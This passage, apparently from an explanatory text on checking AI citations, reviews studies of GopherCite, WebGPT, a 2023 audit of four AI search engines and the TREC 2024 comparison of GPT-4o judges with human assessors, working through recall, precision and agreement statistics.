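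| Answer | Evidence | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Passage chosen by annotators | 83.5% |
| GopherCite | Quote chosen by the model | 80.0% |
| Gold | Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| Gold | First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Gold | Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The raters seem to have read the evidence, because they rejected nearly all of the gold answers from the top row when the evidence was a random sentence (bottom row). Random sentences are easy to reject, though, so we can't infer much from this about how well the raters would catch a quote that almost supports the answer.

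GopherCite's 80.0% is 92 of the 115 questions, and the 83.5% for gold answers is 96. Each figure has a margin of about six percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. On 121 ELI5 questions, raters marked 67% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible. Those raters came from a wider pool that had passed only a short attention check, so the questions may not be the only reason for the lower score. When GopherCite could decline the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward model scores, its results rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

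The raters rejected 19 of the 115 gold answers, even though human annotators had chosen both the answer and the evidence. Some annotators may have made mistakes. Some passages may not support the answer without the rest of the article, for example because they refer to a person only as "he". The raters may have found some answers implausible as replies, since many gold answers are only a name or a date. The raters may also have been wrong, or may have known that an answer from the 2018 version of Wikipedia was out of date.

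What GopherCite's 80% means depends on which of these explanations is right. If the gold evidence was often bad, GopherCite came close to a flawed standard. If the raters often rejected good evidence, they probably rejected some of GopherCite's good answers too, and 80% may be too low. It could also be too high, since the raters accepted answers like the one about Swiss watches. Someone would have to re-examine individual verdicts to find out. The 83.5% measures how these raters treated evidence that other people had accepted, and is not an upper limit on how good an answer can be.

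### Supported, plausible and false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues showed raters each answer with its quote, and the raters marked 59.3% as supported and plausible. When raters instead saw the same answers without quotes, alongside lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked only 22.4% as truthful and 22.2% as both truthful and informative. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore judged supported and plausible but not truthful.

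Some of these answers relied on advertising or fiction. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible, although their comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues note the training data had not covered cases like these.

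The usual explanation for such results is that a source can support a false claim, but some of the gap between 59.3% and 22.2% also seems to come from raters judging support too generously. The page about Red Bull says that the company's slogan is "it gives you wings", not that the drink gives anyone wings, so a strict rater using the "according to the source" test should have rejected the answer.

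The need to quote a source also made some true answers harder to give. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the model had nothing to quote for the correct answer. Where pages do debunk a myth, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite could find one and answer correctly. It also almost always attempted an answer. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, which may be why the original Gopher, which gave informative answers less often, had a higher share of truthful answers (31.0%). Gopher's share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 21.2%, so learning to cite made almost no difference on that measure.

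WebGPT's best version gave answers that were both truthful and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues credit its improvement over GPT-3 partly to Bing's filtering and partly to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. Grading the sources may have helped, but WebGPT and GopherCite differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show this. WebGPT still sometimes relied on very unreliable pages. For example, when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

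### What each form of evidence lets a judge detect

Suppose another page about the invented Harrow Mill footbridge reads:

> People in the town often say that the flood of 1968 destroyed the bridge. In fact, the flood damaged only the handrails.

Suppose an AI system wrongly claims that a flood destroyed a bridge, and cites a page as its source. Whether a judge notices the error depends on what the system shows the judge.

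| Evidence shown | What the judge can detect | What the judge may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bare link | Whether the page exists, and everything on it if the judge opens and reads it | The whole error, if the judge doesn't open the link |
| The whole page | That the second sentence corrects the first | The relevant sentences, if the page is long |
| Several extracts | Whether they support the claim together, and whether they conflict | The correction, if the model did not select it |
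| One quote: "the flood of 1968 destroyed the bridge" | Whether those words back the claim | The words before the quote and the sentence after it |

A bare link gives access to the most information but leaves all the work to the judge. LaMDA, a Google chatbot from the same period as GopherCite, supported its answers with bare links. A whole page puts the text in front of the judge but may be long. Several extracts can back a claim that no single passage supports, such as a total that combines figures from two websites. GopherCite could not do this because it gave only one quote. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support.

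None of these forms shows what is in sources that the system did not cite, such as the town's council minutes.

A short quote can also make a good claim look unsupported, as in the Castleford case, and very short citations seem harder for models to get right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the chunks by number. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality, which combined precision and recall and was scored by an LLM judge, was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. Limiting the models to single-sentence chunks lowered citation quality by a wide margin in most comparisons but hardly changed the correctness of the answers. In one example, the answer was correct but the citation failed because the model cited a sentence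 that names Alberic III and left out the nearby sentences that state how he was related to someone else.

Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. The precision measure counts a chunk as good if it contains relevant information, and a longer chunk is more likely to contain some. Wang and colleagues tested models rather than people, so their results don't show which length is easiest for people to check.

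### How much time narrower evidence saves

Menick and colleagues said that quotes make checking faster, but did not report timing it. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe a system that selects short passages from the sources, groups those that belong together, and writes one sentence from each group, citing the passages in that group. The researchers timed people as they checked whether the citations fully supported the text, both for this system and for a standard method that cites whole documents. Both methods used Google's Gemini model.

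| Text and citation | Cited text per sentence | Checking time | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 844 tokens | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summaries, short passages | 75 tokens | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Answers, whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
| Answers, short passages | 48 tokens | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

The short passages cut checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. For answers, the cited text was about 45 times shorter, so time fell much less than length. People probably skimmed the long documents, and they still had to read each sentence and decide what it claimed.

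Support fell for summaries but rose for answers. Slobodkin and colleagues reviewed 109 sentences that checkers had called unsupported and found that about 42% were partly supported. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected passage or in the one next to it, so a checker who saw a little more of the page might have accepted some of these sentences. The study doesn't show whether the faster checks were as accurate as the slower ones, because the researchers did not plant errors to see which ones people caught.

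Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) did plant errors when they tested their system, SymGen, in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. In SymGen, a language model describes a table of data and links each number in the text to a cell of the table. The researchers gave 60 people summaries of basketball games, some with an error, and asked whether each summary matched the table. Each person checked two summaries with links and two without. With the links, people took 20% less time but were no better at finding the errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their verdicts and found the task 14% easier.

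How the researchers made the errors may help explain this. They changed the link behind a number to point to another cell whose value differed by at most two. The number in the text therefore matched the cell it linked to, but it was the wrong cell, perhaps a player's rebounds instead of assists. Anyone who checked only that the two numbers matched would have missed the error. A quote can mislead in the same way when its words match the claim but describe something else. But numbers in a table are simpler to check than prose, so the 20% may not apply to quotes.

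*LAQuer* reduces reading in a different way, by showing evidence only when users select part of an answer and ask for the passage behind it. This makes the cited text much shorter, but the method needs many calls to a language model.

### Evidence for and against a claim

Both teams proposed *debate* as a remedy for cherry-picking. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Menick and colleagues, whose team included Irving, suggested an opponent that looks for quotes to refute a misleading one. Neither team tested debate in these projects.

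In the bridge example, the first system would quote "the flood of 1968 destroyed the bridge", and its opponent would quote the next sentence, about the handrails. The judge could then find the error by reading two short quotes instead of the whole page. Debate could also help with claims that no quote can prove. Menick and colleagues suggest accepting the claim that no US president was an AI researcher if an opponent looks for a counterexample and fails to find one. They think statistical claims, such as the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", would need something stronger.

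Debate needs contrary evidence that an opponent can quote. If no page denies that Red Bull gives people wings, the opponent can at best point out that the first quote describes a slogan. Opponents can cherry-pick too, for example by quoting the single study that failed to confirm a well-established medical finding. A judge who sees one quote on each side might then think the evidence is evenly balanced. The judge would still need some way to tell how much evidence each side has and how good it is.

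A recent experiment tested part of this idea on readers, though without opposing AI systems. For *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that splits a cited sentence into claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Clicking an excerpt opens the source at that passage, so readers can see the context. The tool searches all the sources cited in the answer, because the researchers often found important evidence in sources that the sentence itself did not cite.

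Fifteen postgraduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a program that answers questions about the same kind of papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave an average score of 4.0 to the claims rewritten after using the new tool and 2.9 to those rewritten after using the question-answering program. Eight participants included both supporting and contradicting evidence in a rewritten claim, six of them after using the new tool. One participant said that with the question-answering program, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves.

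Each task lasted ten minutes, so the study could not show whether the tool saves time. Kambhamettu and colleagues also did not test whether the tool helps people catch citations that do not support the claims they are attached to. A single AI pipeline chose the excerpts for both sides, so readers would have to read the sources themselves to see any contrary evidence it had missed.

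## The 2023 audit of four AI search engines

By early 2023 the public could use several search engines that wrote answers with citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four of them: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. These raters could open the cited web pages and read the text around a quote, which GopherCite's raters could not do. The answers date from February and March 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The two measures that Liu and colleagues defined, citation recall and citation precision, are still in use.

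### What the raters saw and decided

Each search engine received the same 1,450 questions. Nearly half (700) were old Google searches from the Natural Questions dataset, and 300 came from the ELI5 forum. The rest were how-to searches, debate questions written by an OpenAI model, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "What are the functions of fashion?" The researchers submitted half of the ELI5 questions as soon as they appeared on the forum, before a search engine could find the thread and copy its answers. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the others answered almost all of them.

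Liu and colleagues recruited 34 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Candidates first judged five answers and received personal feedback, and only those who did well could continue. For each answer, a rater then went through three steps:

1. The rater saw the question and the answer without its citations, and rated on a five-point scale whether the answer was fluent and whether it was helpful and informative.
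2. The rater saw the answer's sentences with their citations, and removed any that made no claim about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?"
3. For each citation on the remaining sentences, the rater decided whether the page gave full, partial or no support, and copied out the passages behind a verdict of full or partial support. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also decided whether the pages together fully supported it.

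Liu and colleagues call the usefulness ratings *perceived* utility because raters gave them before checking anything. Step 2 required a citation even for common knowledge, such as "The Pope is Catholic", whereas WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source. In step 3, raters applied the "according to the source" test, reading each sentence in the context of the question and the whole answer.

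Raters could also report that a page was inaccessible, that it both supported and refuted the statement, or that the statement was too unclear to judge. According to the notes on the data released with *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, all three verdicts counted as no support. A citation to a page behind a paywall therefore lowered a system's score even if the page backed the claim.

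### Citation recall, precision and F1

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. The audit treated each sentence as one statement and excluded sentences that raters had removed in step 2. A sentence with no citation counted as unsupported.

*Citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statements, needs a rule for partial support. A fully supporting citation always counts. A partly supporting one counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one of them does so alone. With *N* citations in an answer:

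precision = (fully supporting citations + partly supporting citations that count) / *N*

Liu and colleagues explain the rule for partial support with the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health[1] and lowered cholesterol levels[2]." The first cited page covers only cardiovascular health and the second only cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count. Without this rule, a system would lose points for combining information from two pages.

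One of the paper's small examples has three sentences and three citations. We can take the first sentence to be the one about cycling, which has two citations. The second cites page 2 again, but the page does not support it, and the third has no citation. Only the first of the three sentences is fully supported, so recall is 33%. Its two citations count but the second sentence's does not, so precision is two out of three, or 67%.

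The two measures can move in opposite directions. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues therefore combine them in *citation F1*, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 44%.

Oddly, the rule for partial support can lower precision when a system adds a page that supports the whole sentence. If the system cites a third page for the cycling sentence, and that page covers both the heart and cholesterol, a reader can check the sentence on a single page. But citations 1 and 2 then no longer count as support, so precision falls from 67% to 25%, while recall stays at 33%.

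Later studies have kept the names of these measures but changed the rules, so a precision score means little unless the reader knows which rule was used. *Wyvern* (2026) uses a language model to judge what the citations support. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, so the cycling answer with the extra page would score 75% instead of 25%.

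### The scores

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported about half of the statements, and about three quarters of the citations supported their statements. Liu and colleagues called these results "unacceptably low" for products that already had millions of users.

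The 51.5% recall is a simple average of four very different systems. YouChat often gave no citations, and without it average recall would be 65%. Uncited sentences and sentences with misleading citations both lower recall, but readers can notice a missing citation more easily than a misleading one.

Recall also varied by type of question, averaging 63.4% for Google searches that have a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems wrote unsupported sentences when their search found no page that answered the question directly.

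The released data contain 11,037 verdicts on single citations, of which about 73% are full support, 17% partial support and 10% no support. When a page did not fully support the sentence citing it, it usually supported part of it, which makes the failure harder to notice. Raters may also have trouble separating partial support from none. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), three researchers labelled citations and often confused partly supporting evidence with irrelevant evidence. They had to break each statement into smaller facts to tell the two apart, and they relied on matching keywords when they didn't know the subject.

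### Did the most useful-looking answers have the worst citations?

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, and conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu went further, saying that people should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing.

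The correlation is based on four data points, each a system's average precision and usefulness from the table above. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, roughly one time in 20. The usefulness scores also differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale.

Grouping the same results by type of question reverses the pattern. Across the 12 types of question, the correlation between average precision and average usefulness is about +0.74. Answers to essay questions tended to be less useful and have worse citations, while answers to simple factual questions did better on both. Neither correlation shows whether one system's more convincing answers have worse citations than its less convincing answers to similar questions.

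Liu and colleagues' explanation for their result is plausible, though. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest in wording to the pages they cited. Copied text is nearly always supported by its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were accurately cited but irrelevant.

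Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested this trade-off more directly. They had GPT-4 write several answers from the same source quotes, ranging from mostly direct quotations to a free reworking of the material. They also included plain lists of extracts and Google's Gemini in the comparison. As the text moved further from its sources, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Some of the fall in citation quality came from the instructions for the freest version, which told GPT-4 to add information that was not in the quotes.

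### How well the raters agreed

In the main audit, only one person judged each answer. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 randomly sampled answers. Pairs of raters agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a sentence needed checking, 82.0% on whether a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% on whether a statement was fully supported.

Converting the last figure to Cohen's kappa requires knowing how often raters said "supported", which the paper does not report for this sample. If they said it for half of the statements, chance agreement would be 50%:

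kappa = (0.822 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.64

Raters probably marked more than half of the sentences they judged as supported, even though average recall was 51.5%, because recall counts uncited sentences as unsupported and nobody had to judge those. The 82.2% agreement rate also appears to cover only sentences with more than one citation. If raters marked three quarters of these as supported, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa about 0.53. For single citations, the released verdicts give a better idea of the mix, with 73% full support, 17% partial support and 10% no support. Chance agreement for that mix is 57%, so the observed agreement of 82.0% gives a kappa of about 0.58.

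Liu and colleagues also compared each verdict with the majority verdict of the three raters, and reported F1 scores of about 91 for both questions about support. These scores add no new evidence, because with three raters and two possible verdicts, 82.2% agreement between pairs always means that 91.1% of verdicts match the majority and that one rater was outvoted on about 27% of the statements. Even if the majority was always right, about one verdict in 11 was wrong, and the main audit relied on a single verdict each time. Random errors largely cancel out in averages over thousands of answers, but a shared tendency to be too lenient or too strict does not.

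The raters could easily have shared such a tendency, and agreement figures would not reveal it. They had all learned from the same guidelines. They were paid $1 for each answer with citations and spent about four minutes on all three steps, which left little time to read long pages. The guidelines warned that fluent answers may contain slight, hard-to-spot inaccuracies, but the researchers did not plant any to see how many the raters caught. They also report no expert review of the verdicts in the main audit.

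Another dataset includes a doubtful verdict on whether a source supports an answer. For *HAGRID*, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer questions from Wikipedia passages and hired people to judge the results. In the example that opens their paper, the answer calls Octavia Butler's "Patternmaster" "the first installment" in the Patternist series. According to the cited passage, it was the first novel but became the *last* installment in the series' internal chronology. The dataset labels the answer as attributable, which is right if "first installment" means the first published and wrong if it means the start of the story.

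The audit's verdicts can also mislead when others reuse them. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined them with six other datasets to test automatic checkers. It examined more than 300 cases in which GPT-3.5 disagreed with the human label, and traced 26.8% of them to the human raters having seen the whole page while the model saw only the passages that raters had copied out. A verdict of "supported" may therefore be correct for the page but wrong for the extract stored with it.

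### Checking the answers again in smaller units

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, had new raters check part of the audit's data in much smaller pieces. They used a language model to turn each sentence into short question-and-answer pairs, each covering one relation between an event and something involved in it. For example, a news summary mentions "a man who died of measles", but the article says the cause of death is still unclear. The model produces "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? From measles", which it does not. A rater who judged "the man died of measles" as one claim could reject it without showing which part was wrong.

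The raters first marked whether the source mentioned or implied each answer phrase, such as "a man". If it did not, every question with that answer automatically counted as unsupported. The raters then judged the remaining questions against the source.

Cattan and colleagues took 41 answers with 189 sentences from the audit and turned them into 1,296 questions, about seven per sentence. Three people judged each question. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for news summaries and nearly 0.8 for short biographies. Cattan and colleagues attribute this agreement to the small units, since raters assess only one thing at a time. The 0.67 is only slightly above the 0.53 to 0.64 estimated for the original audit, and the figures are only loosely comparable because the units differ. In addition, one decision about a phrase in the first stage can settle several questions at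 once, which may raise agreement.

Cattan and colleagues did not compare their verdicts on the search answers with the original ones, so their study does not show how many of the audit's "supported" statements would fail a closer check. They made that comparison only for the 74 news summaries, which earlier raters had checked by marking unsupported words. The new raters found unsupported details in ten summaries that the earlier raters had passed. On review, seven of the ten did contain errors, two could be read either way, and one was a mistake by the new raters. One of the ten said that the United States had suspended talks meant "to try to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but according to the article the talks were meant to sustain one. Checking smaller units seems to help raters catch more errors, at least in news summaries.

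In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 80 answers to questions about videos, in which AI models cited moments in the picture or sound, and split the answers into facts. Raters agreed 86.1% of the time on whether the cited moments supported a fact, which Wan and colleagues compare favourably with the audit's 82.2%. But they give no kappa, and many more of the claims in their data lacked support, so the two percentages do not show which raters were more reliable.

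Wan and colleagues' raters agreed on which facts needed checking only 73.7% of the time, compared with 94.6% in the audit. Their task was harder because they had to separate what a video shows from the model's own reasoning about it. In the audit, nearly every sentence needed checking, and the software did not let raters remove a sentence that had a citation. Wan and colleagues resolved disagreements by keeping every fact that at least one rater had marked for checking.

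### What checking costs

Judging whether sources support an answer takes much longer than judging whether the answer looks useful. For HAGRID, Kamalloo and colleagues hired four experienced annotators, who first decided whether each sentence of an answer was informative and then whether the cited passages supported it. The second decision took three to five times as long because the annotators had to read every cited passage carefully. These were single passages from Wikipedia, so the difference would probably be larger for whole web pages.

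The project took about 1,400 hours at $15.20 an hour, or roughly $21,000. The annotators judged the informativeness of all 3,214 answers in the training set, but the budget only allowed them to check support for 754 (about 23%). Of those, 73% passed.

Human checking costs more with smaller units. Cattan and colleagues paid $2.50 per search answer, compared with $1 in the audit. More precise citations can make checking faster. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), raters needed 31 seconds per claim when the system cited passages, 14 when it cited short extracts, and 9 when it tied each extract to a single claim. The last method also produced the shortest citations, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 14 to 9 seconds came from linking extracts to claims.

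People who check citations as part of their work are also short of time. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 peer reviewers named time constraints as a challenge in verifying a manuscript's citations, and 96 said that verifying them took substantial mental effort. Large audits now often use language models instead of people. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined the videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites. It used three LLM judges to assess 11,943 pairs of claims and videos, and used people only to check how reliable the judges were.

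## TREC 2024: trained assessors, GPT-4o and a second human compared

When LLM judges do most of the checking in an audit, the results depend on how closely those judges agree with trained people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for GPT-4o on about 11,000 citations. The data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event where research groups run their systems on the same task and assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, judge the output. Both the LLM judge and the answers date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about judging methods than about current AI systems.

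### What the judges saw

The organisers chose questions from Bing's search logs that had no short factual answer, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Each system wrote an answer, split it into sentences, and could cite up to 20 passages per sentence from a collection of 113.5 million. Each passage was ten sentences cut from a web page, typically 500 to 1,000 characters. The judges had much less to read than in the 2023 audit, which used whole pages, but they could not look at the rest of the page.

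Research groups submitted 146 sets of answers. The budget covered judging only 45 of them, the top two from each group for each form of the task, on only 36 of the questions (TREC calls them topics). To cover that many topics, the assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence, so they could miss support for sentences that combine sources. In the 2023 audit's cycling example, they would have seen only the page on cardiovascular health and marked the sentence as partly supported.

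NIST trained the assessors, who used the 2023 audit's labels for each citation: full, partial or no support. GPT-4o chose from the same labels and gave no reasons. Its prompt used a form of the "according to the source" test and the audit's warning about fluent answers.

The assessors judged the citations for 22 topics (6,742 citations) from scratch. For the other 14 topics (4,165 citations), they also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it, which Thakur and colleagues call post-editing.

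### Weighted precision and recall

The TREC scores give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support:

weighted precision = total points / number of citations judged

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences in the answer

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it (0.5 points), the second has one that fully supports it (1 point), and the third has no citation. The total is 1.5 points, so weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50.

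Only one citation was judged per sentence, so weighted precision and weighted recall differ only if a system leaves sentences uncited. One system scored 0.70 on precision but 0.45 on recall because it left many uncited.

These measures have the same names as those in the 2023 audit, but the scores are not comparable. The audit counted a partly supporting citation fully or not at all, depending on the sentence's other citations. TREC always gives it half a point, so choosing between "partial" and "none" changes a system's score as much as choosing between "full" and "partial".

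### How often GPT-4o and the assessors agreed

| Condition and judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: assessors | 2,752 (41%) | 1,652 (25%) | 2,338 (35%) |
| From scratch: GPT-4o | 3,110 (46%) | 2,421 (36%) | 1,211 (18%) |
| Label shown: assessors | 1,812 (44%) | 1,076 (26%) | 1,277 (31%) |
| Label shown: GPT-4o | 2,045 (49%) | 1,330 (32%) | 790 (19%) |

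GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of citations when the assessors judged from scratch, and to 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label. Thakur and colleagues do not report kappa for these figures, but we can calculate it from the label counts. Chance agreement is about 34% when the assessors judged from scratch (0.41 × 0.46 for full support, plus 0.25 × 0.36 for partial support, plus 0.35 × 0.18 for no support) and about 35% when they saw the label.

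From scratch: kappa = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) ≈ 0.33

Label shown: kappa = (0.721 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.57

A shorter version of the study with two NIST researchers as co-authors, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gives the full breakdown. This is the one for judging from scratch:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
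|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: none** | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessors to 31% of citations and a lower one to 13%. When the labels are converted into points, GPT-4o's average is 0.64 and the assessors' is 0.53, so the systems would have looked noticeably better if only GPT-4o had judged them. Most of this gap comes from disagreement over whether citations gave "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o and the assessors chose "full support" at fairly similar rates, but the assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often.

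*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a related task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a question. Its LLM judges overrated passages, but less when they answered a yes/no question than when they used a graded scale. Merging "partial" and "none" in the TREC data raises agreement in the from-scratch condition to 74% and kappa to about 0.47.

Goo and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected more than half of the passages that did support a scientific claim, so the model is not lenient in general. How strict an LLM judge appears depends on the prompt, the labels it can choose from and the people it is compared with.

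Thakur and colleagues also do not report how often two NIST assessors agreed on a random sample of the same citations, a figure that would help readers interpret the 56%. If two assessors would have agreed on only 60%, GPT-4o did almost as well as a second assessor would have, but if they would have agreed on 85%, it did much worse.

### Did the label influence the assessors?

The rise from 56% to 72% may reflect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An assessor who can't decide between "partial" and "none" may keep the label GPT-4o gave. The rise would then show that GPT-4o influenced the assessors, not that it judged those topics better.

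The results for each label fit this explanation. When GPT-4o chose "partial support", assessors working from scratch chose the same label 33% of the time, and assessors who saw GPT-4o's label did so 59% of the time. Agreement rose less for "full support" (from 66% to 76%) and "no support" (from 76% to 84%). Partial support leaves the most room for doubt, so a suggestion should matter most there. The rate of outright contradictions, where one judge chose "full" and the other "none", hardly changed (7.4% from scratch and 7.6% with the label shown). Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that assessors still overruled GPT-4o when it made an obvious mistake.

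However, the label could also have helped. An assessor who sees "full support" after finding no support in the passage may reread it and notice a sentence they missed. This would raise both agreement and accuracy, and the agreement figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

The two conditions also used different topics, which weakens the comparison. The 14 topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's labels may have been easier to judge. GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in both sets, which is mild evidence against a large difference, but topics with the same share of supported sentences can still differ in how clear-cut the cases are. A cleaner test would have one group judge citations with GPT-4o's labels and another group judge the same citations without them.

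In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran such a test on another task, in which crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines with themes from a fixed list. They took the majority view of five people per excerpt. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's picks as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts tagged "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

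The experiment also shows that an LLM judge can score higher when it is tested against people who have seen its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against the workers who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. The suggestions made the workers more confident but did not save them time. The size of the effect may differ at TREC, because picking themes is more subjective than checking support and the crowdworkers had less training than NIST's assessors.

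The from-scratch figures are therefore the better guide to how well GPT-4o matches people. As a simple precaution, studies that want both kinds of judgment can show the model's output only after the person has answered (*WhoSaidIt*, 2026). NIST also gave assessors an LLM judge's label for some of the track's relevance judgments. The data page for NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) identifies these judgments, so other researchers can leave them out.

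### A second look at 537 disagreements

To find out whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues drew 15 disagreements at random from each topic. A second human judged 537 of these citations from scratch. Because GPT-4o and the assessor had given each citation different labels, the second human could agree with at most one of them.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor | Matched neither |
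|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch topics | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Label-shown topics | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges "can be a reliable alternative" for judging support. The result suggests that the assessors' labels should not be assumed to be correct, but it is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than it looks because of how the sample was chosen and how the second human tended to judge.

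On the from-scratch topics, the second human's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. On the other topics, it was 0.27 and 0.07. A sample made up only of disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors forces these values to be low. If the second human never made a mistake, and GPT-4o and the assessors were each right in half of the disputed cases, the second human would match each of them 50% of the time. With three labels in equal use, chance agreement is 33%, so kappa would be only 0.25 with either, even if GPT-4o and the assessors had been right about every other citation in the study.

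The sample also leaves out every citation on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of these. If all their shared verdicts were right and the second human was always right, GPT-4o's accuracy on the from-scratch topics would be about 78% and the assessors' about 70%, but nobody checked either assumption.

The second human was also more generous than either of the first two judges, giving "full support" to half of the disputed citations. GPT-4o had chosen the higher label in about 70% of all disagreements, so a judge who always picked the higher label would have sided with GPT-4o about 70% of the time without reading the passages. The second human may have agreed with GPT-4o because GPT-4o read the passages better than the assessors did, or because both were more lenient. One extra judge isn't enough to tell which, and a panel that discussed each case would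 have been more informative.

Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed citations to another language model, Llama-3.1 405B, with the same prompt. On the from-scratch topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This adds little support for GPT-4o's verdicts, since language models often agree with one another more than with people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found this when several models classified the same texts. Schroeder and colleagues also found it when they compared themes. The F1 score was 0.62 between Llama and GPT-4, but 0.44 and 0.47 between each model and the unaided workers. In the TREC sample, both models called about half of the disputed citations "partial support", while the assessors called 47% of them "no support".

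### Disputed citations about Taylor Swift

Thakur and colleagues illustrate the errors with four citations from the Taylor Swift topic and say which judge they consider right.

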